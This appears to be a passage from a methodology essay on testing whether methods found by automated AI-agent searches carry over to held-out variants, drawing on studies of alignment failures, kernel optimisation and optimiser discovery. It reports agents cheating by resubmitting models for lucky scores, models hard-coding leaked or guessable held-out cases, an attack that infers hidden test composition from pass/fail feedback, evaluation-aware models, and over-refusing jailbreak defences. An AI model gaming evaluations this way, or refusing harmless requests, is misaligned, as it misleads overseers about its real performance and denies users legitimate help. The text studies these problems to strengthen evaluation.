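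For a first check, it seems best to choose a near variant that the claim clearly covers. If the gain disappears there, that is evidence against the claim, whereas on a far variant the mechanism may no longer have been present. But a variant can also be too near, such as new inputs for sumcheck that still have two tables. The change should move the property outside the values measured during the search.

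### One change or several

A failure is easiest to explain when the variant changes only one property. If the variant changes several and the method still wins, that is evidence that the method holds up under a wider range of changes. Which to choose depends on whether the researcher expects to have a failure to explain.

Liu and colleagues changed one main property per task, but several of the variants in Chen and colleagues' study changed more than one. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the held-out test uses a new dataset and adds repeated pushback over several turns. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, it uses a new family of attacks and a new kind of grader. If a method had failed on the jailbreak test, the researchers could not have told whether the attacks or the grader were responsible. One test in the study of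 grid puzzles has the same problem. The study's models did poorly on ARC-AGI, a separate benchmark that differs from the training puzzles in both novelty and difficulty, so the researchers decline to attribute the result to novelty alone. Their grid-size experiment is easier to interpret because it keeps the same family of rules.

One way to get some of both benefits is to start with all the changes together. Suppose there are k properties to test. Testing them one at a time takes k variants. A combined variant takes one run of the comparison if the gain survives, and up to k more to find the cause if it doesn't. If the gain survives the combined variant with probability q, the expected number is at most

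1 + (1 − q)k,

which is less than k whenever q is greater than 1/k. With four properties, the combined variant is the cheaper start if the researcher thinks the gain has a better than one-in-four chance of surviving all of them.

This reasoning has two weak points. First, effects can cancel. If harder problems shrink the gain and a more lenient scorer inflates it, a combined success doesn't strictly show that the gain would survive each change alone. Second, combining changes tends to make a task much harder or much easier, which may leave no room for a gain to appear. I expect single-change tests to be worth the extra runs more often for a method that came out of a long search, where shortcuts are a real possibility, than for one with a well-understood explanation.

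### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues state rules for their variants, which makes their study a useful example. It covers ten *alignment failures*, ways in which a language model behaves contrary to its developers' wishes, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and making up facts. For each failure, the researchers chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed the failure clearly.

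Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and a monitor checked its code. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test examples. They also knew that a held-out benchmark existed, but not which one it was.

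The score for each benchmark was the share of the headroom that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Headroom is the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1, so a method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes 50 percent of it. A negative value means the model got worse. The search maximised the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80, 80 and 0 percent has an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of 0, so this objective favoured methods that improve every benchmark.

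The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This filter was fairly coarse, allowing drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the instruction-following score somewhat.

The held-out benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks used in the search, but with a different distribution of cases. A failure on a different mechanism would be hard to interpret, and a method could pass on the same distribution just by fitting it. For some types of failure, the researchers could not find a separate benchmark, so they split one in two. For privacy, they used part of a benchmark in the search and held out its questions about European data-protection law. This is an easier test than a new dataset because both halves have the same authors, style and scorer.

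For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers also ran open-ended audits and tried larger models.

Before using any safety benchmark, they required three things of it:

- The untrained model scored below 0.9.
- The untrained model scored above 0.05.
- The benchmark had at least 25 cases that its scorer could grade independently.

The third rule sets a bare minimum of 25 underlying scenarios. If someone writes 10 scenarios and fills each with 100 different names, the benchmark has 1,000 rows but only 10 cases under this rule. The benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average.

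The researchers also read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark to check that the labels were correct and that the responses showed the behaviour being tested. A small model that misreads a new format may produce nonsense, which the scorer counts as deception or compliance. Benchmarks for the same failure also had to differ from one another in at least one of domain, data source, scorer or style of interaction.

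Reading examples takes perhaps an hour and protects against a quite ordinary reason for a failed check. Suppose that a variant consists of yes-or-no questions and a fraction e of its labels are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy a then scores

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e),

so every gain shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 10 percent wrong labels, a ten-point gain looks like eight. A reader who looks at 25 random examples has a 93 percent chance of meeting at least one wrong label if 10 percent are wrong, but only a 40 percent chance if 2 percent are. The inspection therefore catches the errors that would do most harm to the check.

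### Headroom on the variant

The rules about the baseline's score exist to leave the method room to improve on it. On a scale that ends at 1, the method's gain cannot exceed 1 minus the baseline's score. If a method gained 0.10 on the original setup and the baseline scores 0.95 on the variant, the gain on the variant can be at most 0.05, half the original, even if the method is perfect. The number-theoretic transform in the kernel study had the same problem.

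Gains shrink well before they reach the limit, and they shrink at the bottom of the scale too. For illustration, suppose that a method triples the odds of solving every problem, and that all problems in a test are equally hard:

| Baseline solves | Method solves | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 98% | 99.3% | 1.3 |

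The method is equally good in every row, but its gain ranges from 1.3 to 25 points. A small check would probably miss the gains in the first and last rows. A researcher who moved from the middle row to the last would see the gain almost vanish and might wrongly blame the method.

Dividing by the headroom corrects for some of this but makes noise worse near the ceiling. With 25 cases and a baseline of 0.9, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.04, which is 40 percent of the headroom.

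*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) offers evidence that tasks of medium difficulty are the most informative. Using eight benchmarks, Ndzomga proposed testing new agents only on tasks that earlier agents had solved between 30 and 70 percent of the time. This cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent while largely preserving the ranking of the agents, and it gave more reliable rankings than random samples of tasks did. A new variant has no such history, but running the baseline on it gives a rough idea of its difficulty, so it makes sense to do that first and adjust the variant before running the method. If the researcher tries several variants and keeps the one with the lowest baseline score, that score is probably low partly by luck, and the researcher should rerun the baseline on new cases.

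Chen and colleagues give a different reason for the lower limit. A score near zero may mean that the model lacks an ability altogether, and a method that changes its behaviour cannot help with that. The limit is a reasonable default, but it can exclude good variants. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search for an extra reward that would help a learning agent explore small grid worlds. The 0.05 rule would have excluded its held-out task, because an agent with only the ordinary task reward scored 0.004 and solved the task in none of 20 runs. With the reward from the search, the agent scored 0.457 and solved it in four.

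In the same experiment, a reward from an earlier paper, which had information about which events matter on this task, led to success in all 20 runs and a score of 0.768. The task was therefore solvable, with plenty of room above the baseline. Where such a reference method exists, running it is better than relying on a fixed lower limit, because if the reference method also fails, the new method's failure is little evidence against it.

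### How many variants

A variant can satisfy all these rules and still give an unrepresentative answer. Chen and colleagues found a good example when they let a team of agents optimise a single benchmark instead of several. The failure was *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys hostile instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team worked only on Open Prompt Injection, and the researchers then tested its winning method on three other benchmarks:

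| Benchmark | Use in the search | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Optimised | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | Unseen | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | Unseen | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | Unseen | 69.4% |

A researcher who picked InjecAgent for the portability check would have found almost the whole gain intact, while either Tensor Trust test would have shown no gain or a loss. Chen and colleagues conclude from the Tensor Trust results that the method was specific to surface features of one benchmark. That seems too strong, because the method worked about as well on InjecAgent, which has a different format and domain. Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent may share a mechanism that Tensor Trust lacks. The Tensor Trust attacks come from an online game in which players try to break each other's prompts, and extracting a secret is arguably a different problem from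 slipping an instruction into a document. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

InjecAgent was also the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection, so the narrow method would have passed that test. The held-out result alone therefore could not have distinguished the narrow method from the main study's winner. The winner had more support because its search also had to improve results on both Tensor Trust tests.

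The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each of which optimised one benchmark. Together the teams proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3 percent of the headroom for the HarmBench team, 24.2 percent for the JailbreakBench team and 79.2 percent for the StrongREJECT team. When the researchers tested each team's overall winner on three benchmarks it had not seen, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every team, one unseen benchmark improved and two got worse. Reporting each variant separately is worthwhile because gains and losses offset each other in the average.

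Some variants should also include cases where the method ought to do nothing, as the jailbreak searches illustrate. The easiest way to resist jailbreaks is to refuse everything. The researchers filtered out methods that refused too many harmless requests, and on HarmBench these rejected methods closed 80.1 percent of the headroom, while the accepted ones closed 28.6 percent. Some rejected models complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests. Such a model would probably have scored well on a second jailbreak benchmark too, but a handful of harmless requests would have shown that it refused too much.

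In both experiments, one of the three unseen benchmarks showed an improvement. A researcher who tested only one, chosen at random, would have had a one-in-three chance of being misled, while testing any two would have revealed at least one failure. The sample of failures and models is small, so the exact fractions mean little, but the results suggest that one variant is too few to support any claim broader than that variant. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* acknowledges that its claim of transfer rests on a single held-out task.

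Two or three variants seem a reasonable minimum for a general claim, if they come from different sources. The two Tensor Trust tests came from the same game and gave similar answers, so they are weaker evidence than two independent tests. *MLS-Bench* uses at least three settings per task. In one of its experiments, the search had access to scores from only two of the three. Those scores held steady or rose while performance on the hidden setting fell, so the two visible settings were evidently not varied enough to stop the search from favoring methods that did worse on the third.

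More variants also bring more chances of a false alarm. If noise hides a real gain on each variant 20 percent of the time, and the noise is independent, the method will appear to fail on at least one of three variants 49 percent of the time. Requiring a win on every variant would then reject about half of all good methods. When the results are mixed, rerunning the variant where the method failed, with more cases, makes more sense than discarding the method straight away. If the failure persists, the claim should exclude the conditions under which it occurs.

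## Keeping the comparison fair and the variant unseen

Even a well-chosen variant gives a misleading result if the researcher tunes the method on it more than the baseline, or if knowledge of the variant influenced the method's development. The researcher can prevent most of this by making a few decisions before the run.

### Freezing the method and tuning the baseline

The basic procedure is to stop changing the method, run it and the baseline on the variant, and score each once. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* to test programs that AI agents had improved. The programs predict properties of molecules, such as how quickly the liver clears a drug. In each search, the agents could change only one part of the program: how it described the molecules, the model code or the training data. The researchers took the version with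 the best average validation score from each search, froze its code and data, retrained it from scratch, and scored it once on test molecules whose measured properties the agents had never seen. They scored the baseline on the same molecules.

The retraining used the same data split as the search, so the validation score should be the same as before. If it isn't, something changed during the freeze, and the researcher can find out before using up the test.

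The table shows some of the results for three benchmark collections. Gains are fractions of the baseline's score.

| Benchmark | What the agents changed | Gain on validation | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC | Model code | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| TDC | Training data | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| MoleculeNet | Model code | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Polaris | Model code | 0.066 | 0.042 |
| Polaris | Training data | 0.022 | −0.019 |

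The largest validation gain on TDC almost disappeared on the test molecules, which Ning and colleagues attribute to luck in picking the best of 100 trials. On Polaris, the agents had added measurements from laboratory tests unlike the benchmark's own, which made the predictions worse. The test molecules come from the same collections as the validation molecules, so they are closer to a fresh sample than to a deliberately shifted variant, but the procedure is the same for both.

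The baseline in this study was a strong standard program that was not tuned for individual tasks. The agents had about 30 trials on Polaris, so some of their gain of 0.042 might have come from ordinary tuning, which would have helped the baseline too. The researchers therefore gave a standard tuning tool the same number of trials on the same family of models. It gained 0.010, or 0.006 when it also rescaled the target values as the baseline did. Tuning seems to explain at most about a quarter of the average gain.

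However, the average combines tasks on which tuning had very different effects. On clearance by human liver cells, the baseline scored 0.682, the tuned version 0.732 and the agents' version 0.737, so tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On solubility, tuning lowered the score from 0.597 to 0.576, while the agents raised it to 0.619.

An equal number of trials doesn't guarantee equal resources. The agents' winning version averaged the predictions of several models trained with different seeds, whereas the tuning tool returned a single model. Averaging often helps on small datasets, so a baseline that averaged over seeds would have been a useful further control.

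Tuning the method more than the baseline favours the method even when all settings are equally good. Suppose noise gives scores on the variant a standard deviation of two points. The best of ten scores will then be about 3.1 points too high on average, so trying ten settings for the method and one for the baseline gives the method an average advantage of about three points. If both get ten settings, the inflation roughly cancels. It is better still to choose the settings on some of the variant's cases and compare the method and baseline on the others.

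### How much retuning to allow

Some methods need different settings on a new setup, but a researcher who adjusts them too far ends up testing a different method. Optimisers, the rules that update a model's weights during training, are an example. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used an automated search to find one called Lion. The standard optimiser, AdamW, changes some weights more than others, while Lion changes every weight by the same amount and uses the data only to decide the direction. Lion's updates are usually larger overall, so it needs a smaller learning rate and a stronger pull of the weights towards zero. A researcher who gave Lion AdamW's settings would mostly learn that those settings don't suit it. The Lion researchers tuned every optimiser separately for each task.

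There are three possible rules, and each tests a different claim:

| Rule | What may change on the variant | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| No retuning | Nothing, although a training method trains again | The method works as it stands |
| Hyperparameters only | Numerical settings, within agreed ranges and a fixed number of trials | The design works for a user who tunes it |
| Redesign allowed | Anything, including the code | The search procedure can find a good method for the new setup |

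The no-retuning rule suits a finished program or prompt that people will use without adjusting it. Gallego applied it in the kernel study by running the final programs unchanged on the held-out configurations. The hyperparameters-only rule suits most training recipes, because nobody would train a new model without choosing a learning rate. If a recipe fails with its old settings but succeeds after retuning, only its design carries over, and users will need to plan for tuning.

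Ning and colleagues' comparison across benchmarks falls under the rule that allows redesign, because they ran new searches for each collection. Better training data gave the largest test gain on TDC, while better model code gave the largest on Polaris and MoleculeNet. This is evidence that the search procedure works on several collections, but not that any particular change would carry over, because nobody tested the changes found on one collection on another.

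It can be hard to tell whether a constant is a setting or part of a method's design. The raw program from the Lion search multiplied the learning rate by 0.0002 and used a weight-decay factor of 0.46, while the AdamW program the search started from used 0.001 and 0.01. Chen, Liang and colleagues treat such constants as tunable settings. They kept two other constants, which control how quickly the influence of old updates fades in Lion, as defaults, but on language tasks they retuned these too, for both optimisers. Retuning both was fair to AdamW, but it means that the language results support Lion's design rather than its default settings.

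The researcher should decide how much retuning to allow before seeing any result. Otherwise they may be tempted to start with none, allow some after a failure, and end up redesigning the method while still reporting a success for the original.

### Deciding what would count as failure

In the August 2026 study of alignment failures, Chen and colleagues made every agent write a short paper before training a model, describing the method, why it might work, the data and the settings. The system then froze the text and later published it with the result. A monitor approved the exact code, and any edit required new approval. These rules prevent an agent from inventing a rationale afterwards. But the papers contained no predicted result, so they fixed the method but not which outcomes would count against it.

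A portability check needs a note that sets both a minimum gain and a maximum acceptable loss. One or two sentences are enough, such as "The method fails if its average gain over the three variants is below two points, or if it loses more than three points on harmless requests." The note should also include the number of runs and the plan for handling a result close to either threshold.

The pass mark should account for noise, which can differ a lot between tasks. Gallego counted a 5 percent speedup as a win. Gallego also repeatedly measured four of the kernel study's starting programs, and the score varied by 0.1 to 0.6 percent on three tasks but by about 10 percent on the number-theoretic transform. A 5 percent speedup on the transform could therefore easily be noise, though it is solid evidence on the other three tasks.

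Fixing the number of runs matters because repeated attempts produce lucky passes. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 agent runs, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". People can also repeat runs for better reasons, such as suspecting that a failed run had a bad seed. But if a useless method has a 10 percent chance of passing one run, it has a 27 percent chance of passing at least one of three. A researcher who wants to repeat a failed run should repeat the baseline too and average all the runs, including the failed one.

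### Checking for side effects

A method can keep its gain on the variant by sacrificing something that the score doesn't measure. In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak searches, the methods that the over-refusal filter rejected scored far better than the accepted ones on HarmBench and also on StrongREJECT, where they closed 95.2 percent of the headroom, compared with 43.1 percent for the accepted methods. The filter required a model to comply with at least 58 percent of harmless requests, so even with an accepted method, a model could refuse up to 42 percent of them.

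The researchers' filter for general ability could detect only large drops in score. They rejected a method if its 95 percent confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. Each test had 200 or 300 questions. For a model that gets 60 percent of 200 questions right, the interval extends about 6.8 points in each direction, so two such intervals separate only when the scores differ by about 13.6 points. This is fairly close to the researchers' estimate of 11 to 13 points.

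The winning methods for five of the ten failures lost between 9.5 and 12 points on instruction following, and all of them passed the check. The winning method for a sixth failure, reward hacking, lost 10 points in mathematics and also passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. I think a loss of 10 points is substantial for a model that people will use.

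They could have made the check more sensitive without collecting more data. Requiring two separate intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing whether the difference between the scores is above zero. In the 60 percent example, testing the difference directly would flag drops as small as about 9.6 points, rather than 13.6. A drop of 9.6 points is near the bottom of the range of losses that passed. Both models also answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question would usually detect even smaller drops.

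Which side effects to check depends on what the method could make worse. A faster program might use more memory or return wrong answers, and a training recipe might take longer or fail on some seeds. In later experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model more likely to detect that it was being evaluated, because such a model might behave well only during tests. They also optimised against all ten failures together, since fixing one can make another worse.

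These checks are worth running on the variant as well as the original setup. A method may lead to few refusals of harmless requests in one format but many in another, and the baseline's score on the same requests shows whether the method or the format is responsible.

### How a variant turns into a development set

Suppose the method fails on the variant, the researcher changes the method, and the new version passes. The researcher has now used the variant to choose the method, as they did with the original evaluation. Some of the improvement may be real, but some may come from luck or tuning to the variant's particular cases, and the researcher can no longer use the variant to distinguish these. This can happen even if the researcher never looks at individual cases, because a single "pass" or "fail" is enough to influence which version they keep.

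Organisers of machine-learning competitions face this problem on a large scale, because participants who submit many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard can gradually fit their predictions to the hidden data. Organisers had tried limiting the number of submissions and rounding the scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed an algorithm with a theoretical guarantee. It reports a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so participants can't use small chance improvements to guide their next submission.

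Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a *reusable holdout* in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The researcher accesses the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares each requested result on the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more results.

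These tools work less well for a small check with several searchers. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports an attack that makes participants' scores on the Ladder badly misleading when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder handles many submissions from one account but may fail when one participant has many accounts. Several agents that share their results are much like one participant with many accounts, so limiting each agent's feedback doesn't limit what the group learns.

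*The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends a stricter division, in which researchers form hypotheses on an exploration set and use separate data only to confirm them. Ning and colleagues similarly distinguish limiting access to the held-out data during a search from certifying the winner afterwards, once it can no longer change. Certifying afterwards seems better for a portability check, because the variant usually has few cases and a single comparison at the end needs no special algorithm.

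### What a few looks cost

Gallego gives a bound on how far feedback can inflate a score. Suppose that an evaluation has N cases drawn independently from the population of interest, that the score on each case lies in a range of width B, and that the search receives k bits of feedback in total. A better-or-worse answer is one bit. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the winner's true average score is no more than r below its measured score, where

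r = B·√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

With k bits of feedback, a search can follow at most 2ᵏ different paths, which together contain at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates. We can list these candidates before drawing any cases, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given candidate's measured score is too high by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). Multiplying this by the number of candidates limits the chance that any of their scores is too high by that much. Setting the product equal to β and solving for r gives the formula. The search affects the bound only through k, so the bound holds whatever the strategy or intentions behind the search.

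Take ten better-or-worse comparisons, three configurations and β = 0.05. Then

r = B·√((11 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 6) ≈ 1.33B.

A score can't be wrong by more than its whole range, so this error bound guarantees nothing. The table compares it with the bounds for other amounts of feedback. I calculated the first row myself from the same formula.

| Feedback before the final score | k | r with 3 configurations | Configurations needed for r = 0.1B |
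|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.78B | about 185 |
| Ten better-or-worse answers | 10 | 1.33B | about 530 |
| Three exact timings in each of ten rounds | 1,920 | 14.9B | about 67,000 |

The last row describes the feedback that the models in the kernel study received. The first row shows that even one clean look at three configurations guarantees very little. Passing a small variant doesn't prove that a method is portable, even if the variant was kept secret, but secrecy makes a failure easier to trust and removes one explanation for a success.

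Gallego shows that a simple attack can come close to the worst case the bound describes. In the example, 48 test cases come from 12 types that are equally common in the population, and the attacker groups the types into six pairs. For each pair, the attacker submits a program that does better than a reference program on one type and worse by the same amount on the other, then asks whether it beats the reference overall. It wins only if the first type happens to have more cases in this test. After six answers, the attacker knows the more numerous type in every pair and writes a program that favours all six. Because the types are equally common, this program's true average score is the same as the reference program's, but in simulations its measured score was about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale.

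Real searches don't necessarily behave like this attacker. In the kernel study, most wins carried over even though the bound guaranteed nothing about them. The theory also assumes randomly drawn cases, whereas Gallego chose the configurations by hand. So the bound is a reason not to rely on the search score, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

### Removing the held-out case from view

Information about a variant can reach a search that never runs on it. In the kernel study, the descriptions of three cryptographic tasks accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration. Gallego later ran new searches on these tasks, once with the original descriptions and once with every mention of the held-out configuration removed, and kept everything else the same.

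With disclosure, four of the nine winning programs contained a branch written for the held-out configuration. After the removal, none of the four searches produced such a branch. The clearest effect was on a number-theoretic transform from a cryptographic scheme called Kyber. The searches measured programs with the modulus 3329, and the held-out configuration used 8380417. The table gives speeds on the held-out configuration as multiples of the starting program's speed:

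| Model | Modulus disclosed | Modulus removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |
| Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |

With disclosure, GPT-5.5 wrote separate fast code for each modulus. Without it, the model tuned the program to the modulus 3329, which made it slower than the starting program on the held-out modulus. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had hidden a failure to generalise.

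The code supports that conclusion better than the speeds do. Each condition had only one search, and the other two models did much better once the modulus was gone, which the experiment doesn't explain. Across all three tasks, seven of nine programs passed with disclosure and eight of nine without it. I think the experiment is good evidence that models will use a held-out case if they find it in the prompt, but weak evidence about how much this usually inflates the result.

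On a hashing task called Keccak, the leak made little difference. The held-out configuration used the same core computation as the measured ones, so programs without a special branch still ran more than ten times as fast as the starting program.

Chen and colleagues kept their held-out data under a user account, with file permissions that let only the evaluator read it. The agents submitted models and received overall scores. But held-out information could still leak through a careless sentence in a prompt, a file name or an old log. Gallego added an automatic check that the held-out values did not appear in the prompt. This check takes little effort and would have caught the original mistake.

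### Guessable variants

Keeping the variant secret doesn't work if the search can guess it. After Gallego removed the held-out configuration from a task on chains of hashes, GPT-5.5 still wrote a special case for the held-out width of 32 bytes, which is standard in a published signature scheme. It tuned the other widths equally well, so the gain was real. But a program that tuned only the measured and standard widths would also have passed, and it could have been slow at every other width.

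The Kyber modulus has the same weakness, because only a handful of moduli are in common use and a program could include a branch for each. If the researcher instead draws the problem size at random from 100,000 possible values, a program with 128 special cases has at most about a 0.13 percent chance of including the right one. Gallego proves more generally that when no single value is likely, branches for particular values can inflate the score only slightly.

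Some sizes, such as powers of two, are also popular choices. Two simulation tasks in the kernel study used held-out grids 192 and 1,536 cells wide, which are not powers of two. GPT-5.5's programs for these tasks had special code for some power-of-two widths, so that code didn't apply to either held-out grid. A held-out width of 512 would have been a poorer choice, because a model could easily have written special code for it.

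An unusual value protects only against code that recognises exact values. A program can also divide sizes into ranges, with fast code for small problems and slow code for large ones. In one of Gallego's simulations, an attack that used ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as one that named individual sizes. Other programs rely on the statistics of the data, like the bucket program that needed evenly spread points. Catching either kind requires changing a property that matters to the method, such as using a much larger size or a different distribution, however hard the new value is to guess.

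An agent may also be able to guess which public benchmark will serve as the held-out test. Chen and colleagues' agents could search the web, and other agents had surveyed the published benchmarks for each failure, so InjecAgent would be a natural guess for prompt injection. The monitor prohibited training on any benchmark's data, which reduces the risk, but an agent could still prepare for the general format. Cases written or drawn after the method is frozen avoid the problem because nobody can leak or guess their answers beforehand.

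### Checks during a search

It is sometimes worth giving up an unseen variant and using it during the search to avoid wasted effort. The search that produced the Lion optimizer is an early example. Its programs competed on small training tasks that took less than 20 minutes on one chip, but the intended tasks could be more than 10,000 times as large. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on *meta-validation* tasks with bigger models and longer training.

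They often found that a program's score on the small tasks kept rising while its score on the larger tasks began to fall. They called this *meta-overfitting*. In one search it started after about 15 percent of the run, and in another after about 90 percent. Across 50 searches, about half began to meta-overfit early, and those that began later tended to produce better programs.

To save computation, the researchers tested programs in stages. They tried a program on a task 100 times the original size only if it had beaten the baseline on one ten times the original size. They then simplified the winning program by deleting steps that made little or no difference, partly because they expected simpler programs to generalise better. Each stage works like a portability check in which the task size changes. But the researchers also used the stages to choose the winner, so passing them is weaker evidence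 than passing a test that had no part in the choice.

The later tests on full-size tasks therefore mattered, and their results varied. Lion beat AdamW by about two points on an image-recognition test with one model, but by only 0.65 points when the training images had strong random distortions. On some large language and image-text datasets, the difference was not statistically significant. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers for language models, still recommends validating discovered optimisers especially carefully across model sizes and training regimes.

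Monitoring a search this way helps only if the gain carries over at first. In Ning and colleagues' search over model code on TDC, the validation gain rose steadily while the test gain stayed near zero from the first saved version, so stopping earlier would not have produced a better method.

In the alignment study, Chen and colleagues were open about reusing a variant. They first compared each top method with the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. They then used the same benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further tests, and from that point called it a validation set. For the final test, they ran open-ended audits, which had played no part in the choice, on both the original models and larger ones. The benchmark results on the larger models are less independent than the audit results, because Chen and colleagues had used that benchmark to help choose the method.

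### A short protocol

1. Freeze the method's code, data, prompts and settings, and confirm that it still reproduces its original gain.
2. Write down the claim, the retuning rule, the number of runs, the limits on side effects and the result that would count as failure.
3. Draw or write the variants' cases now, with some values that nobody would guess. If the variants already exist, search every prompt, file and log that the developers or agents could see for mentions of them.
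4. Run the baseline, and use only its results to adjust the variants' difficulty.
5. Run the method and the baseline with the same tuning budget, choosing settings on cases that don't count towards the final comparison.
6. Run the side-effect checks on both, and report the result for every variant.
7. If the method changes afterwards, treat these variants as development data and test the new version on fresh ones.

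## How large the check must be and how to measure transfer

Even a fair check can be inconclusive if the variant has too few items. In an invented example, the baseline solves 300 of the 500 items in the original setup, and the method solves 350. On a variant with 100 items, the baseline solves 60 and the method solves 66. The gain has fallen from 10 percentage points to 6, either because the method has lost part of its advantage or by chance.

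### A paired comparison

The method and the baseline answer the same items, so the researcher can compare them item by item. An item is *fixed* if only the method solves it and *broken* if only the baseline does. The standard error measures how much the gain would typically vary from one sample of items to another, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain.

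| | Items | Fixed | Broken | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 2.05 | 6 to 14 |
| Variant | 100 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 4.65 | −3 to 15 |

To get the standard error, score each item as +1 if fixed, −1 if broken and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gain g. The average of their squares is the share of items that changed outcome, c. The variance per item is therefore c − g², and with n items

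standard error = √((c − g²) / n).

On the original setup, c is 110/500 = 0.22, so the standard error is √((0.22 − 0.01)/500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points. Someone who kept only the two totals would have to treat them as independent scores, which would raise the standard error to 3.0 points. They would need more than twice as many items to get the same precision, so it is worth saving the result for every item.

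The variant's interval includes both 0 and 10, so the check rules out neither a complete loss of the gain nor complete transfer. A simple count also fails to rule out a complete loss. The method changed the outcome of 22 items, and if each change had been equally likely to be a fix or a break, there would have been 14 or more fixes about 14 percent of the time.

The drop from 10 to 6 is even less certain, because both gains contain error. Its standard error is √(2.05² + 4.65²) = 5.1 points, so the interval for the drop runs from −6 to 14. To show that the gain shrank, the researcher has to test the difference between the gains directly. It isn't enough that the gain was significant on the original setup and not on the variant, since the lack of significance is partly due to the variant having a fifth as many items. If the variant consists of edited copies of the original items, the researcher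 can compare the gain on each copy with the gain on its original, which usually gives a smaller standard error.

### How many items

Suppose that the researcher will count a gain as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain g, the researcher therefore needs g to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Substituting the formula above and solving for n gives

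n = 2.80² × (c − g²) / g² ≈ 7.85 × (c − g²) / g².

If 22 percent of items change outcome, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 165 items, and detecting a 5-point gain takes about 680. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

| Items | Chance of detecting 10 points | Chance of detecting 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19% | 8% |
| 100 | 59% | 19% |
| 165 | 80% | 28% |
| 680 | over 99% | 80% |

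With 100 items, as in the example, the check would miss a 10-point gain about two times in five, even if the gain transferred in full. Setting a pass mark doesn't remove the problem. If the mark is a gain of at least two points on these 100 items, a useless method will pass about a third of the time.

The number of items needed also depends on the share that change outcome. If a method fixes 10 percent of items and breaks none, the check needs only about 70 items, because no breaks offset the fixes. The researcher can estimate this share from the original run and use it to plan the size of the variant.

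Showing that a gain has shrunk takes more items than showing that it exists. If the original run had 500 items, the variant needs about 260 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 points to 0. No number of variant items would give the same chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5, because the standard error of the drop would have to be at most 1.79 points and the original run alone contributes 2.05. A researcher who wants to detect partial losses like this has to enlarge the original test too.

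In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a research agent called Arbor with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. One task was to improve the program that controls an agent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The agents could use 36 tasks for development, and the other 53 served as the test. Claude Code gained 16.7 points on the development tasks but only 1.9 on the test tasks. Jin and colleagues cite these results as a visible sign of overfitting, but their sample is too small to support that conclusion.

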